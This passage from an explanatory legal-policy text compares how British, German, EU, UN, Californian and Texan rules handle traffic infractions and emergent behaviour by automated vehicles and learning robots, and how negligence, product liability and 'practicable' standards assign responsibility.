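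Once a vehicle is authorised, this tolerance no longer applies, and a single infraction entitles the minister to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement. If 1,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day and commit one infraction per 100,000 miles, probably a better record than most people's, the fleet gives grounds for suspension about once a day, even if every car passes the test. The two provisions are compatible because the minister may act but does not have to. However, a company cannot work out from the Act how many infractions would lead the minister to act.

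The minister can also take milder steps, by issuing a compliance notice that requires the company to make similar infractions less likely, or by imposing a monetary penalty, even for a first infraction. Regulations may tie the maximum penalty to the company's turnover, which would hurt a large company far more than Austin's $300 tickets.

The "authorised self-driving entity" must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the test, including after software updates. A licensed operator may also be involved, to deal with problems during driverless journeys. If the vehicle commits an infraction, the minister can penalise the self-driving entity unless the operator "wholly caused" it by breaching its own licensing rules. In Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus. If the same thing happened in Britain and the assistant worked for a separate operator, the self-driving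 entity could hardly claim that the operator was the whole cause, because its own design let one person's answer decide what the vehicle did. The Act therefore allows the minister to penalise the company that can change the design.

The rule on police directions is less satisfactory. An officer's direction to an automated vehicle has the same force as a direction to a driver, provided that the vehicle's equipment "could reasonably be expected to receive and react to" it. The Waymo that followed an officer's signal and then drove off when traffic hid the officer would probably have committed an infraction, since it had plainly received the direction. But what the equipment could reasonably be expected to do depends partly on its design and on the authorisation requirements. If those requirements are lax, a car that cannot read hand signals may be treated more leniently than one that reads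 them but does not retain them.

### Careful and competent drivers

Whether a vehicle travels "safely" depends on a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires the government to write this statement so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads become safer overall. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

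In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the law firm CMS expects the Act to apply in full in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). So the best-worded duty among these statutes does not yet bind anyone. A few smaller provisions already apply, such as one that extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to self-driving equipment and its software.

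Under the first of the draft principles, automated vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as those at roadworks. This principle makes no exception for low-risk breaches, and it goes further than the law because much of the Highway Code is advice. However, the minister need only have "particular regard" to the principles. They can also conflict. For example, a car behind a broken-down van may have to choose between obeying traffic law and behaving as other road users expect.

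The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argues that early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, that accident figures vary in quality between police forces, and that nobody can know a vehicle's accident record before authorising it. An EU regulation on automated driving shows how large the first problem is. It suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible benchmark. By the formula used earlier for school buses, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this benchmark takes

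$$\frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 30 \text{ million hours}$$

without a death. A thousand cars driving 20 hours a day would need just over four years.

The argument is much weaker for traffic infractions, which are far more common than deaths. A company could show that its cars commit fewer than one infraction in 10,000 miles by driving 30,000 varied miles without an infraction, if someone checked every mile. The government could therefore set a numerical threshold for "acceptably low risk" for at least the more ordinary offences, and companies could test their cars against it.

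In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents favoured comparing machines with careful and competent drivers, and 39 per cent opposed it. Some critics thought this standard too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. Companies replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. According to *Automated vehicles*, the standard is already more demanding than the average, because the average includes distracted and intoxicated drivers.

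This is a good answer to the charge that the standard is too low, but "careful" and "competent" are still open to interpretation. The department turns them into behaviours that an examiner can look for, such as anticipating hazards. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, more concretely imagines a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An engineer could at least find such people and record how they drive.

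Under the tenth draft principle, the human driving data used for comparison should represent people who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. A company that used every driver in the German motorway recordings would be comparing its cars mostly with people who broke the law.

All ten principles concern how vehicles behave on the road, and none covers how many cars a company may run for each remote assistant. That ratio mattered more in San Francisco's blackout than any single car's driving. Britain could regulate it through the operator's licence, because the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows rules on how operators detect and respond to problems.

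### Type approval and national traffic rules

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, requires an autonomous vehicle to have technical equipment that can comply, by itself, with the traffic rules addressed to drivers. The section has no equivalent of Britain's "acceptably low risk", but it requires an ability to comply, and one mistake does not prove that a car lacks that ability.

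Under the same section, a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself into a minimal risk condition, suggest a manoeuvre and send data to a human "technical supervisor", who may approve the suggestion. For example, a car behind a broken-down van would stop, propose crossing the solid line and wait for permission. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger people.

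Requiring a supervisor to approve each exception is better than letting each company decide privately when its cars may break the rules, because a person has to consider each case. But it also recreates the conditions for San Francisco's backlog. If a storm brings down trees on 50 streets, every car that meets one will need approval on the same afternoon. The supervisor may also make the wrong decision if their picture of the scene is inaccurate or incomplete.

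In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the terms for type approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Under type approval, an authority examines a design, and the manufacturer can then build many vehicles to it. The system must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, and member states can still decide where such vehicles may drive. A manufacturer with one approved design may therefore need to make it follow several countries' traffic rules.

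The United Nations extended type approval on 24 June 2026, when its vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks. The draft quoted in the British consultation requires a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027. A parallel global technical regulation has no direct force, so each participating country must write it into its own rules, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

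Neither UN text replaces national traffic codes. An approval can show that a manufacturer has a sound method for making its cars obey traffic rules, but not that a car that obeys the rules in one country will obey them in another. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, a motoring federation, supports the new rules but regards them as the beginning of a framework, not as definitive proof that the technology works.

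### Notices in California and fines in Texas

In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw an empty Waymo make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it and spoke to a company representative through the car's speakers, but they could not issue a ticket. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that California law allowed officers to cite only a licensed human for a moving violation.

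Since 1 July 2026, California police officers who observe an alleged traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. At a traffic stop, the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming. The officer then leaves the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends it to the company's address. The manufacturer must submit the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving appeared dangerous.

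The DMV then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the company has to correct. If the company cannot correct the problem, or the violations continue, the department can restrict or suspend its permit. It can also limit a fleet's size, its speed, and where and in what weather it operates. A limit on fleet size is unusually well suited to emergent problems such as the blackout backlog, which no rule about a single car would have prevented. Under another new power, local emergency officials can order companies to direct their fleets out of an area within two minutes, although a car waiting at a dark junction for an answer may be unable to leave.

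The notice carries no fine and no points on a licence. Smith, the law professor who analysed the San Francisco jams, told Popular Science that it is "an indirect mechanism to enforcement". Matthew Raifman, a traffic safety specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared it to the notice of violation that a regulator issues when a power station pollutes more than its permit allows. A plant can lose its permit for serious breaches. He thinks the main benefit is an official record, which did not exist before.

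But that record will have large gaps. An inspector can put a sensor in a power station's chimney, but a traffic violation enters the record only if an officer sees it. The manufacturer also has the most to lose from the notice, yet is responsible for passing it to the DMV. Cruise's incomplete crash reports are a reason to be wary of this, although a company that withholds a notice risks its permit, and the police could keep a copy. Smith raises a different difficulty. One company may develop the driving system, another install it, and a third own the cars, so an officer at the roadside has to work out who the manufacturer is.

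The number of notices issued so far does not seem to be public, so it is too early to judge whether the procedure changes how companies behave. The DMV rarely used its stronger powers in the past. According to an earlier analysis for the California State Assembly, it had taken only two actions against manufacturers since the state began authorising automated vehicles. The November 2026 freeway ban shows that the department is willing to act, but the ban followed a series of incursions that Waymo itself had reported to the federal regulator, and the department did not need accumulated notices to impose it.

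Self-driving services still need enforcement after they pass the checks required for launch. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a car manufacturer must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase and write a safety case. A car that commits no violation in 50,000 miles could still have a true rate as high as three per 50,000 miles, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which was covering two million miles a week in autumn 2025, would commit 120 violations a week.

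Texas took almost the opposite approach. Since 2017, its Transportation Code has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when officials assess compliance with traffic law. Police can therefore cite the company, as they did in Austin over the school buses. The vehicle also has to be "capable of operating in compliance with" traffic law, a phrase close to Germany's. But state law bars cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles, which helps explain why Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stay off the roads at certain hours. Texas had no permit for these services that it could suspend until a 2025 law created one for driverless commercial vehicles.

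For a long time, California could withdraw a self-driving car company's permit but could not ticket its driverless cars, while Texas could issue tickets but had no permit to withdraw. The power to withdraw a permit matters more, because a $300 fine may influence a driver who earns $200 a day, but a robotaxi company can treat it as a running cost. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, with fines totaling $65,065, according to Washington Post figures cited by Popular Science. That is about $110 a ticket, and parking legally may well have cost more.

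### Machines that go on learning

Robots that are not road vehicles come under different rules. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most robots in factories and warehouses and addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that develops through machine learning.

Manufacturers already have to assess a machine's risks before they sell it. Under the new regulation, the assessment must include hazards from the machine's later learning if they are foreseeable at the time of sale and result from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. If "intended" covered only the results the maker wanted, the rule would miss most of what can go wrong. The maker of the wall-following robot, for example, intended it to become faster, but not to drive through the middle of the room. It is more sensible to read the rule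 as requiring the maker to consider whatever can foreseeably follow from the kind of learning it built in.

Besides relying on foresight, the regulation requires that the control system of a self-evolving machine not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time. Like the beacon at the cloakroom's fire exit, a fixed boundary keeps the robot out of a place regardless of what the robot has learned or whether anybody predicted it, but it doesn't protect against what the robot learns to do inside the boundary.

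The manufacturer must also make it possible to keep records. Data on decisions made by software-based safety systems must remain available for a year so that the authorities can check whether the machine conforms. A log of interventions and safety software versions must be kept for five years after each upload. An investigator could use it to find out which version was running when a robot hurt someone. If a factory robot had a fault similar to the one behind Waymo's school-bus violations, such records would help connect it with a particular software release, like Waymo's August release.

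Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. An independent body must be involved if machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, whether in a safety component or in a system built into the machine. A camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when they come close would need outside assessment. A robot that learns faster routes but relies on a conventional bumper to stop would not, because the learning part has no safety function.

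This division gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the parts that protect people, which is mostly good. But emergent harm often starts in parts that nobody regards as safety functions, such as the two features behind Waymo's school-bus violations. If a warehouse robot had two similar features, the manufacturer might classify both as ordinary software, in which case no outsider would examine how they worked together.

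It is also unclear how far the regulation's special rules apply to robots whose models learn only before sale. A vision-language-action model can be trained on huge amounts of data and then stay fixed until the next update. Its behaviour has then stopped evolving in the ordinary sense, but its designers still do not know everything it will do. If the special rules applied only to machines that keep learning in use, a manufacturer could avoid them by freezing each model before release and sending out a new one every month.

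### A delivery robot that takes a shortcut

A hypothetical example helps compare these regimes. A small delivery robot carries groceries along pavements at walking pace, learns from every trip which route is quickest, and shares the result with the rest of its fleet. After three weeks, the robots find a gap in a fence and start crossing a private garden to save three minutes, and forty of them now drive through a flower bed each day. Their map shows buildings and streets but not who owns the land between them.

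The robot probably counts as machinery in the EU, so the Machinery Regulation would apply to new models from January 2027. Whether the regulation keeps the robots out of the garden depends on how the manufacturer has defined the "movement space". If it consists of the pavements and crossings in a list of streets, the control system should have kept the robots out, and an authority could require a correction. If it is a circle of two kilometres around the shop, it includes the garden. The regulation is mainly about safety, so it would not force the manufacturer to draw the boundary along property lines. The learned route planner would not need outside assessment either, since its job is to save time. The year's worth of safety data might show every time a robot braked for an animal without showing why it chose the garden.

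In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers vehicles "intended or adapted for use on roads", and a pavement beside a road usually counts as part of it. The robot may therefore need an authorisation and a licensed operator once those provisions are in force. Using it without them would be an offence on a road or in another public place, but not in the private garden. Even if the company has both, driving through the garden may be an offence under another statute. Trespass by itself is normally a civil wrong in England, not a traffic infraction, but the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive a mechanically propelled vehicle without lawful authority onto land that is not part of a road. If the robot is such a vehicle, every crossing is probably an infraction, and the fact that it taught itself the route would be no excuse.

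The minister could then suspend the authorisation or fine the company. A redress notice can order compensation, but it is available only for losses to road users, so the gardener's claim for the flower bed would fall under the ordinary law of liability.

Germany's Road Traffic Act allows an autonomous vehicle to operate only in an approved area, which the Act defines as public road space. If these rules covered the robot at all, the garden would be off limits whether or not trespass breaks a traffic rule. The drafters had shuttle buses and lorries in mind, but this is still the clearest prohibition of the shortcut in any of the regimes.

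The EU and UN type-approval rules would require nothing of a delivery robot in a garden, because they cover classes of vehicle such as cars, vans, lorries and buses. UN expert groups have noted that delivery robots may need their own category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. California's notice would not help either, because it depends on an officer seeing an automated vehicle commit a traffic violation. Traffic law does not apply in a garden, and an officer is rarely there. Texas makes the company answerable for the robot's compliance with traffic law, so its rule would not cover the garden either.

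The company's quickest repair would be to mark this one garden as forbidden. The robots would then resume searching and might find a gap in another fence, just as Waymo's cars found new ways into closed lanes. A British compliance notice could prevent this, because it can cover "similar" infractions and specify a result instead of a particular repair. The minister could order the company to keep its robots off all land they have no permission to cross. The company would then need a map of permissions, and it would have to decide whether a robot may cross land where the map is blank or must stay on the pavement, which takes three minutes longer.

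## Who answers for behaviour that nobody foresaw

A regulator can fine the delivery company or suspend its fleet, but the gardener still wants compensation for the flowers. That normally comes from liability law, much of which depends on fault. In negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant did not take reasonable care. Reasonable care does not include guarding against a danger that no reasonable person would have thought of, so the claim fails unless the danger was foreseeable. The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind.

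Two British cases show how courts have decided liability for accidents that nobody foresaw. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the vapour exploded, and he was severely burned. He won because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a bath of molten cyanide at a factory. A splash was foreseeable, but instead the heat changed the cover chemically and the liquid erupted a minute or two later, injuring a man nearby. Nobody then knew that the material could do this, and the man lost on appeal.

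When a robot injures someone by doing something unexpected, its maker will liken the event to a natural disaster that nobody is responsible for, while the injured person will argue that the robot was a defective product and the maker is liable.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible for what a learning machine does. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. An operator who follows the manual of an ordinary machine knows what the machine will do, and so has control and is responsible for the result. If the machine does something other than what the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

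A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that no manual describes, even when it has no fault in the usual sense. If it learns by trial and error, it has to make errors to improve. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict these errors, so neither has enough control to be responsible. Matthias thinks that society won't give up such machines and must therefore deal with the gap in responsibility.

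One of his examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change its gait to improve its performance. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops round the flat and injures a small child.

The manufacturer probably could not have foreseen the gallop. But it had built a robot dog that moves among children, let the dog change how it walks, and rewarded it for saving energy. The manufacturer could easily have foreseen that the dog would try some fast gaits and that a fast robot might run into somebody, which makes this case much closer to the lamp than to the eruption. A speed limit would have protected the child without anyone knowing which gait the dog would find.

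Matthias considers foresight of this statistical sort and rejects it. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he writes, is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but the law of negligence does not demand a guarantee. In a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost $B$ is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

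$$B < P \times L,$$

where $P$ is the probability of the accident and $L$ the loss if it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each robot dog has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of injuring a child, that an injury costs €5,000 on average, and that a dog lasts five years. The expected harm is $5 \times 0.0001 \times 5{,}000 = €2.50$ per dog. If a speed limiter costs €1 and prevents nearly all of these injuries, leaving it out is negligent. The calculation needs an estimate for all the dogs together, but no prediction about any one of them.

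Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". In law it is often the main point, because injured people can sue over the decision to design and sell the machine, even if nobody had much control over it when the accident happened. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, likewise argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily lead to a responsibility gap.

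A smaller gap remains because some machines will surprise everyone, as the cover in the cyanide bath did. Even a manufacturer that takes every precaution worth its cost will cause some injuries, for which it deserves no blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes this gap look worse than it is, because the law can make a company pay for injuries that were not its fault.

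### A program that bought ecstasy

The standard small example in discussions of robots that break the law is the Random Darknet Shopper, a program with no body. The art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote it in 2014 and gave it a weekly allowance of $100 in bitcoin, according to Time's *Random Darknet Shopper drug buying robot freed*. It picked items at random from an illegal online market and had the sellers post them to a Swiss gallery. In Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*, the artists say they wanted a work "which is out of our control". The program made 13 purchases, according to Vice, including $48 worth of ecstasy. It also bought counterfeit clothes, untaxed cigarettes and a set of fire brigade master keys, as Gorton (2015) reports in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*.

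The artists could not have known that the program would buy ecstasy, or in which week. But they had set it to shop on a market known for drugs. Even if only one affordable item in ten had been an illegal drug, the chance of buying at least one in 13 purchases would have been $1-0.9^{13}$, or about 75 per cent. Under the Swiss Criminal Code, people act intentionally if they consider an offence possible and accept that it may happen. So the random choice was a weak defence, and the artists relied on artistic freedom instead. They told The Guardian, in an interview quoted in Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping including drugs master keys and stash* (2015), that "we are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code".

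The authorities seized the program and its purchases in January 2015, the day after the exhibition. Three months later the public prosecutor dropped the case and returned everything except the ecstasy, which the authorities had tested and destroyed. According to the artists, the prosecutor wrote in the order that possession of the drug was "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate". Thomas Hansjakob, speaking for the authorities, gave CNBC a more practical reason: the ecstasy was safe in the display, and the artists had never intended to sell or consume it (quoted in Entrepreneur).

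Neither reason concerns the program's unpredictability. The prosecutor did not find that the program was to blame, or that nobody was. The decision therefore would not help a company whose delivery robot takes a stranger's parcel, because the company could hardly claim to be starting a public debate.

### Calo and Balkin on what is new

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, discusses a similar case in which a program shops at random on Amazon and might buy Nazi memorabilia in France, where selling it has led to litigation. He argues that three qualities set robotics apart for the law. Robots can do physical harm, people respond to them as social beings, and their behaviour is emergent, meaning unpredictable in a useful way. He prefers "emergent" to "autonomous" because today's robots do not intend anything.

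He argues that manufacturers build unpredictability into robots because they want them to find solutions that no person would have thought of. The law therefore can't simply treat it as a defect and tell manufacturers to remove it. Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, and negligence requires a foreseeable risk. If a cleaning robot does its job in a surprising way and badly injures someone, there may be no perpetrator.

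Robots can also interact in ways that make it hard to prove who was at fault. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a court can infer negligence without further proof, provided the warehouse had exclusive control of it. A patient injured after several robots have helped with diagnosis and treatment may be unable to show that any single company had exclusive control.

Calo expects the law to rely less on foreseeability and more on keeping risks at a tolerable level. He also suggests that legislators could make it a minor offence to deploy a machine capable of a particular harm if that harm then occurs. This would make prosecution easier, but it could punish a manufacturer that had taken every sensible precaution.

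*The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) accepts much of this but denies that technologies have essential qualities from which legal problems follow. Balkin argues that emergence matters to lawyers only because existing law has no easy answer to it. What people notice about a technology also changes with how they use it. Thirty years before the paper, for example, making calls away from home might have seemed essential to a mobile phone.

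Balkin therefore looks for other sources of unpredictability besides learning. One company may build a robot's body, another its operating system and a third an add-on, while updates keep arriving over the internet. The combination can produce a fault, and each company can blame the others. Balkin also predicts that people will be opportunistic, claiming credit for what their robots do well and stressing emergence when something goes wrong. Waymo's statements fit this prediction fairly well. The company presents its low crash rate as an achievement and called the San Francisco blackout a "novel challenge".

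Balkin's account explains more of the cases than Calo's. The behaviour of Waymo's cars at school buses was emergent, but one company wrote the software, owned the cars and ran the service, so nobody had to ask who should answer for it. A household humanoid with parts and software from four companies could raise that question even if it failed in a familiar way. Calo's account is stronger in criminal law, where a court cannot make up for a missing intention by finding out which company did what.

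### Strict liability and how foresight returns

Balkin mentions liability without fault as a traditional solution, though he worries that it may stifle innovation. Under strict product liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The owner of the robot dog would no longer have to argue about what its designers ought to have known.

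In the United States, however, courts still require foreseeability when they decide whether a defect was the legal cause of an injury, as Calo points out. Foreseeability is also part of an influential test for defective design in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under this test, which is close to a negligence standard, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's "foreseeable risks of harm".

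Strict liability also covers only products, and American courts have generally required these to be tangible. A court held that an encyclopedia that wrongly described a poisonous mushroom as edible was not a product. Calo thinks robot software sold separately might also fall outside strict liability, although courts have allowed claims where faulty software caused physical injury.

### The European directive

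The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, defines software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a directive from 1985. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a robot it sells is still liable for the robot.

Suppose a company sells Matthias's robot dog in an EU country in 2027, and two years later the dog gallops into a child. The dog is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The company can therefore hardly defend itself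 by arguing that the dog was safe when it was sold.

The 1985 directive gave manufacturers a defence if the defect probably arose after they had put the product into circulation. The new directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, if these were within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates to the dog counts as having control, so it can be liable for such defects even if they arise later.

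The child's parents must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If they present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the dog's movement logs. The court must presume a defect if the company disobeys that order, if the dog broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the parents need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

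The directive also eases Balkin's problem of many hands. If the company that made the dog and the supplier of its learning software are both liable, the parents can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies can argue about their shares afterwards.

Foresight matters again in the last defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when it put the product on the market or while it still controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, whether or not the manufacturer had it. The outcome then depends on how the court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that the robot would gallop on a particular carpet to save power, but any competent roboticist could have discovered that it can learn to move dangerously fast.

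An English decision on the 1985 directive supports the broader description. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before anyone could test a bag of blood for the virus. The court rejected the defence because doctors knew that some bags would be infected, even though they couldn't tell which. A manufacturer that knows its learning robots will sometimes find dangerous movements is in much the same position. The decision does not bind judges in the EU, but the preamble to the new directive supports the same conclusion.

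Member states may also remove the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, while Spain excluded it for food and medicines and France for products from the human body. The new directive lets states keep such rules and, under certain conditions, introduce them for particular kinds of product. Where the defence remains, a robot manufacturer can try to prove that its robot's behaviour could not have been discovered.

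### A verdict against Tesla

An American jury considered a related argument in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a Tesla using the Autopilot driver assistance system ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had bent down to look for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla blamed him alone. Autopilot is not an automated driving system, because it requires a driver to supervise it.

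In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver two thirds at fault and Tesla one third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Juries do not publish reasons, but this one heard claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. The claimants argued that Tesla should have prevented people from using the system on roads it was not designed for.

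Nobody could have foreseen that a driver would drop a phone at that junction, but this kind of accident was foreseeable. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla. The company had already said it would appeal, and a jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

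### What companies change in advance

A company that thinks only about money will compare the cost of a precaution with what it expects to pay, not with the harm itself. If a fraction $q$ of the harm ends in compensation, it will take the precaution when

$$B < q \times P \times L.$$

For the robot dog, the expected harm was €2.50 per dog and the speed limiter cost €1. If families recover only a fifth of their losses, because most cannot prove a defect, the company expects to pay 50 cents per dog and leaves the limiter out. If easier proof raises the share to three fifths, the company expects to pay €1.50 and fits the limiter. The European presumptions could therefore change designs even if few cases reach a court. Punitive damages, like those against Tesla, can have the same effect by offsetting what a company doesn't pay for other injuries.

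Strict liability has some effect even where nobody can think of a precaution. A company that must pay for harm that nobody foresaw has a reason to sell fewer learning robots at first, keep them away from children, or freeze what they have learned until somebody has tested it. But this works only if the company has the money or insurance to pay.

It hardly works for small harms spread over many people. Suppose Waymo's honking had kept 200 neighbours awake for 14 nights, and each would have paid $20 a night for quiet. The total harm would be $56,000, which might well justify a software fix, but each neighbour would have lost only $280, and few people would hire a lawyer for that. The European directive would not help them either, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not lost sleep or the time that passengers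 lose on a bus stuck behind a stalled robotaxi.

The neighbours could ask a court to stop the noise as a nuisance, or try to bring a joint claim, but somebody would have to organise it. In fact, a resident's livestream made the noise embarrassing for Waymo. The residents of the dead-end street had no similar way to apply pressure, and probably no claim, since the cars were using a public road lawfully.

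## What "as far as is practicable" asks of engineers

Compensation comes only after somebody has suffered harm. The second EPSRC principle applies earlier, during design and operation, when people should keep the robot within the law "as far as is practicable". The group behind the principles never explained the phrase, but British judges were interpreting it long before robots existed, mostly in claims by injured workers.

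### Practicable and reasonably practicable

*Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said the test compares the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should be given.

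*Adsett v K & L Steelfounders* (1953) concerned a duty to protect workers from dust and fumes as far as was "practicable", without the qualifier "reasonably". The employer had installed an extractor as soon as somebody thought of it, and the Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable for the period before then. A measure is practicable only if people, especially experts, know about it and the industry can apply it. But according to a blog's summary of the case, *Adsett v K & L Steel Founders and Engineers Ltd* (2010), the employer must take a measure once it is known and feasible, however expensive or inconvenient.

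"Practicable" is therefore the stricter word. *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* (1998) require employers to enclose dangerous parts of machines with fixed guards to the extent that this is practicable. Where it isn't, employers must use other guards or protection devices, and where those aren't practicable either, aids such as push-sticks that keep hands away. A fence around a robot arm that welds car doors is plainly practicable, and an employer can't omit it because of its price. An arm that hands tools to a mechanic could not do its job behind a fence, so the employer would probably have to fit a device that stops the arm before anyone reaches a dangerous part.

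Suppose a radar could detect ground markings under wet leaves but cost twice as much as the delivery robot from the first chapter. The maker would have to fit it if "practicable" in the EPSRC principle has its strict legal meaning, but could probably leave it out if the word means "reasonably practicable". A duty that covered every law and every robot and ignored cost would be extremely severe, so the group probably meant something closer to "reasonably practicable", which is also the standard for most general duties in British workplace law.

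Both standards depend on what people know. No measure is practicable against a danger that nobody has connected with the machine, so a manufacturer has a defence if its robot's emergent behaviour is something nobody had imagined. That defence is unlikely to work again after the first incident, because the danger is then known. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, anyone accused of breaching a duty with either qualifier must prove that it was not practicable, or not reasonably practicable, to do more. Engineers therefore have a reason to record which precautions they considered and why they rejected some of them.

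### Pricing an extra sensor

Suppose a company runs 400 delivery robots, and an extra sensor near the floor would help them detect people's feet. It costs £600 to fit and £50 a year to maintain, and each robot lasts eight years. Across the fleet, the sensor would prevent two injuries a year, each worth £10,000 in treatment, lost work and pain. These numbers are invented. The comparison is

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}}=\frac{400\times(£600+8\times £50)}{8\times 2\times £10{,}000}=\frac{£400{,}000}{£160{,}000}=2.5.$$

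Under Learned Hand's formula, leaving the sensor out would not be negligent, because the sensor costs more than the harm it prevents. The British test is stricter. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"*, its guidance on keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable", that a company must adopt a measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure may therefore be required even if its costs exceed its benefits. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 would not.

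HSE has no formula for the cases in between. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis reports a rule of thumb that its nuclear inspectors used as a starting point. Costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. If the sensor costs 2.5 times its benefits, the company should probably fit it to protect the feet of its warehouse staff, but may not have to if it would only protect visitors who seldom meet a robot.

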